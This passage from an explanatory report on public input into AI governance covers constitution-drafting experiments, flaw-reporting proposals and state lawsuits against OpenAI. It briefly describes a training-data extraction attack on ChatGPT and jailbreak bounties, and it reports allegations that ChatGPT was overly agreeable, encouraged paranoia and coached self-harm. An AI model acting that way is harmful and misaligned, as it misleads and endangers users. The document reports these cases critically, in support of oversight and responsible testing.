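
If 90 percent of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.81. Group A was nearly twice as large as B, so if 99 percent of A and 60 percent of B agree, about 85 percent of all participants agree, but the statement scores only 0.59. The cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed the support of at least 72.3 percent of each group.

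*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI but objects that it involves a kind of majority rule. The measure partly answers this objection because it prevented the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it doesn't protect a minority spread across both groups. Suppose 5 percent of each group are disabled people who all oppose a statement, and everyone else agrees with it. The statement would still score 0.90 and go into the constitution.

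The researchers chose the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions for training, so that "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it described good behaviour more often than it banned bad behaviour.

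### How the public's model compared

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so that any difference in behaviour would come from the principles.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| **General knowledge test (MMLU)** | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| **School mathematics test (GSM8K)** | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| **Helpfulness score from human raters** | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
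| **Reliance on social stereotypes** | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

Training the model on the public's principles did not measurably reduce its ability. The model also improved on a test for stereotypes, which asks questions that don't contain enough information to answer and measures how far the model falls back on a stereotype. The improvement was relatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on it.

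Raters also compared how harmless the models were, and the scores differed by 22 points. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which model scored higher. On the usual scale for such scores, a 22-point gap would mean that raters preferred one model about 53 percent of the time, so the gap makes little practical difference.

Some answers differed more visibly. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer. On political questions, the public's model declined more often. Its answers were also slightly less like those of Americans across the political spectrum, probably because the Americans who supplied its principles had asked for impartiality.

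None of these tests directly measured whether the model obeyed the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a particular principle in its constitution. The experiment also left the model to settle conflicts between principles. Participants could ask for an AI that both protects free speech and never says anything hateful, without deciding which matters more.

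The experiment led Anthropic to add a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution, according to the Claude 3 model card of March 2024. Anthropic was not obliged to adopt the results.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

The Model Spec is OpenAI's rulebook for how its models should respond and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that the company ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, describes a later, fuller exercise.

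About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language. OpenAI showed each person 5 to 20 requests on which reasonable people might differ, with four possible answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained their rankings without being asked to read the Model Spec.

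OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 percent figure has some limitations. If it measures how often a person and the model prefer the same one of two answers, guessing would produce 50 percent. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on human preference data, so its agreement with people may sometimes have come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the requests, and a different set could have produced more or less disagreement.

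A researcher and a reasoning model each proposed changes to bring the Model Spec closer to the participants' views. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals for the next version of the Spec, postponed some and rejected others. It distinguished between clarifying a principle it already held and changing the principle, and it was less willing to change the highest-ranking rules. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

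The main proposals that OpenAI did not adopt would have allowed erotica for adults and political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI had reasons for caution that participants had little cause to consider, because they judged one conversation at a time. An answer that helps one campaigner write to one voter may be harmless, but a rule that permits it could allow political persuasion on a huge scale. Participants could also rank erotica without weighing the safety of children who might use the same product. These reasons are sensible, but they led OpenAI to keep its own rules on some of the subjects where the public disagreed with it most.

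OpenAI still describes such work as a source of feedback. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the mechanisms the company is investing in to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. No developer is publicly known to have promised in advance to follow the result of any such exercise in 2026.

### Reporting flaws from outside

Outsiders find faults in a model by using it or deliberately attacking it. Surveys can reveal what people want from a model, but not these faults. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" forever, and it eventually began to print pieces of its training text, including strangers' contact details. The researchers told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

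Unlike these experts, many people who find a flaw do not know how to approach a company. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Shayne Longpre and colleagues from software security, machine learning, law and other fields argued that flaw reporting for AI lags far behind that for ordinary software, and proposed three changes.

The first is a standard report that would identify the model and version, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and explain who might be harmed. It would also record how often the flaw appears, which matters more for language models than for most software because they can answer the same question differently each time. If a flaw appears in 3 of every 100 answers, an engineer who tries the prompt once has a 3 percent chance of seeing it. Trying it 100 times raises that chance to about 95 percent (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

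Longpre and colleagues also want legal protection for people who test models in good faith. Companies' terms of use often forbid attempts to get past safeguards, so a researcher who tries may lose an account or be sued. They ask developers to run disclosure programmes with a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules, such as not taking other users' data. The programmes should cover a wide range of flaws, not just security bugs. Testers would still run some risk without a change in the law, because a company's promise can't stop a prosecutor or another company from acting against them.

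The final proposal is a shared reporting channel. The same trick often works on several companies' models, and a deployer may have built any of them into a product. Someone who discovers such a trick might now have to find five developers, fill in five different forms and guess which deployers to warn. A coordination centre would take one report and pass it to everyone who needs it.

Developers might reasonably worry about the number of reports, because a channel open to everyone would attract mistaken reports and complaints about answers that people simply dislike. A standard form would help staff sort them, but somebody would have to pay for that work. A central store of working attacks would also attract thieves, as would the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.

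Parts of the proposal now exist. The EU Code's ban on retaliating against responsible researchers is the closest thing to a safe harbour, but it covers only the safety research described in the Code and binds only developers that follow it. Some developers also pay for certain discoveries. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT Agent's biological safeguards, but participants had to apply and agree to keep their findings confidential. The programme was much narrower than the one Longpre and colleagues proposed, and it would not have covered the leak of contact details.

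Work on a shared channel for public reports has progressed the least. California's emergency office and the EU's AI Office accept reports from the public, but each collects them for its own government. The Frontier Model Forum passes warnings among its members, which don't include the public. There appears to be no standard form or common channel for the public to report problems to all the main developers. A standard form might have helped in June 2026, when officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was.

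### The attorneys general against OpenAI

Reporting a flaw works only if the company wants to fix it. When people think a company has misled them, they can sue, or their state's attorney general can sue on behalf of many people. On October 14, 2026, eight elected attorneys general sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They came from Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and all but Arizona's were Republicans, as Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) noted. The states coordinated the suits, shared lawyers and used long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

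The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to imitate compassion, so that people would trust it and use it longer. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that they also allege the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents. Iowa cites parents who say that ChatGPT told their teenage son a combination of drugs was safe, and that he died after taking it.

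The legal case depends largely on what OpenAI told its customers. The states allege that OpenAI put profit first while leading people to believe ChatGPT had gone through adequate safety testing. Nebraska accuses the company of breaking the state's consumer protection act, its deceptive trade practices act and a law on designing online services for children, according to KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026).

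The suits also cover the summer's break-ins. In a multistate letter on August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) had already criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. California officials decided that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, but consumer protection laws may apply to what a company told the public about its safety.

Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want civil penalties, damages, and court orders to change how ChatGPT works and protect its users. Some states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports that the states are seeking fines of up to $50,000 per violation. At that rate, twenty violations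 would total $1 million, the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if a court counted each deceived customer as a separate violation.

OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It acknowledged that no system can be perfect and promised to keep adding safeguards. It also said it was reviewing its models for misbehaviour and had found nothing comparable to the July break-in. The company wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

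OpenAI has a partial defence because it introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the states' complaints may have happened before then. The states doubt that the new version is safer. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, said in October that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended. It urged OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe one. No court is publicly known to have ruled on the states' allegations.

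OpenAI also has a point about industry-wide rules, because eight courts could issue eight different orders, none of which would apply to a rival's chatbot. Kris Kobach, the attorney general of Kansas, answered that Congress had received more than 150 bills on the subject and had not even held a committee vote on most of them (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). A company is still responsible for its own advertising, whether or not its rivals' products are dangerous.

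At the announcement, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Sam Altman's view that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and said that she and her colleagues refused to accept that. They disagree about who may set the limit on acceptable risk, a decision that none of the early proposals for dividing responsibility assigned to anyone. A jury could settle part of this disagreement. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, told reporters that he wanted Nebraska parents on a Nebraska jury to decide how people there had been harmed.

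A jury is not well suited to decide some of what the states want. It can judge whether an advertisement misled parents, but juries and judges have no accepted test for whether a self-improving model is aligned with human values. An order that required proof of alignment could therefore amount to a ban.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 after investigating the Hugging Face break-in, seeking to force the company to change its business practices, according to AP's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A day later, Oregon announced a $2.035 billion legal action over children's safety, according to Duncan's *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (2026). Florida had sued in June and asked for a temporary injunction in September, according to Digital Policy Alert's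 *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026). An injunction could make OpenAI change its conduct before a trial.

Such cases can produce results, though slowly. A group of 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its social networks. About three years later, in August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement and stronger protections for young users.

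### Is participation only for show?

Critics of public participation can argue that it makes a company look democratic while the company keeps every decision. Anthropic's researchers and their partners chose who could take part, which statements to remove and where to set the cut-off, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result. OpenAI chose the questions and reviewed the proposals internally. People could vote on how a chatbot should behave, but neither company asked them whether it should release a model.

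Both companies were cautious about claiming legitimacy from public input. Huang and colleagues wrote that they took seriously the responsibility of invoking democratic legitimacy, and warned that their method could distract from public input into a company's larger decisions. OpenAI said that one aim of its work was to make its rules more legitimate, but doubted that a process with many automated parts would be legitimate enough.

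Still, the exercises had some effect. Claude's constitution gained a principle on disability rights, and OpenAI agreed to amend its Model Spec. Both companies published data that let outsiders check their reading of public opinion. There are good reasons not to make such results binding. A thousand survey participants are not accountable to anyone, and most of them had no chance to discuss the questions or hear from people a rule might hurt. A company could keep the final decision and still promise to publish every proposal with its reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

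Lawsuits have real effect because a company that loses one has to comply with the ruling. But they usually begin after someone has suffered harm, and people need information to bring them. Governments can withhold that information as easily as companies can, as the White House did with its framework for early access to models.

Agreement between a company and the public is weak evidence that the public influenced the company, because the company may have wanted the same thing anyway. Suppose the public agrees with 80 of a developer's 100 rules, and the developer changes 5 of the other 20 in response. It can truthfully announce that 85 percent of its rules match public opinion, even though the public changed only 5. If the developer published its intended rules before the public voted, outsiders could count the changes and check whether any of them cost the company money or delayed a product.

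They would also need to test whether the model behaves differently, since a new written rule may have no effect. Participants could say whether the finished rule reflects what they meant. For reports of flaws, it would help to know how many the developer fixed, how quickly, and whether the person who reported a flaw could still reproduce it afterwards.

A release that a developer delayed or changed because the public objected would be even better evidence, but no developer is publicly known to have held back a model because a public consultation went against it. The nearest case is Cornell's 2019 research on GPT-2, but its readers only rated how credible the text was, and nobody asked them about the model's release.
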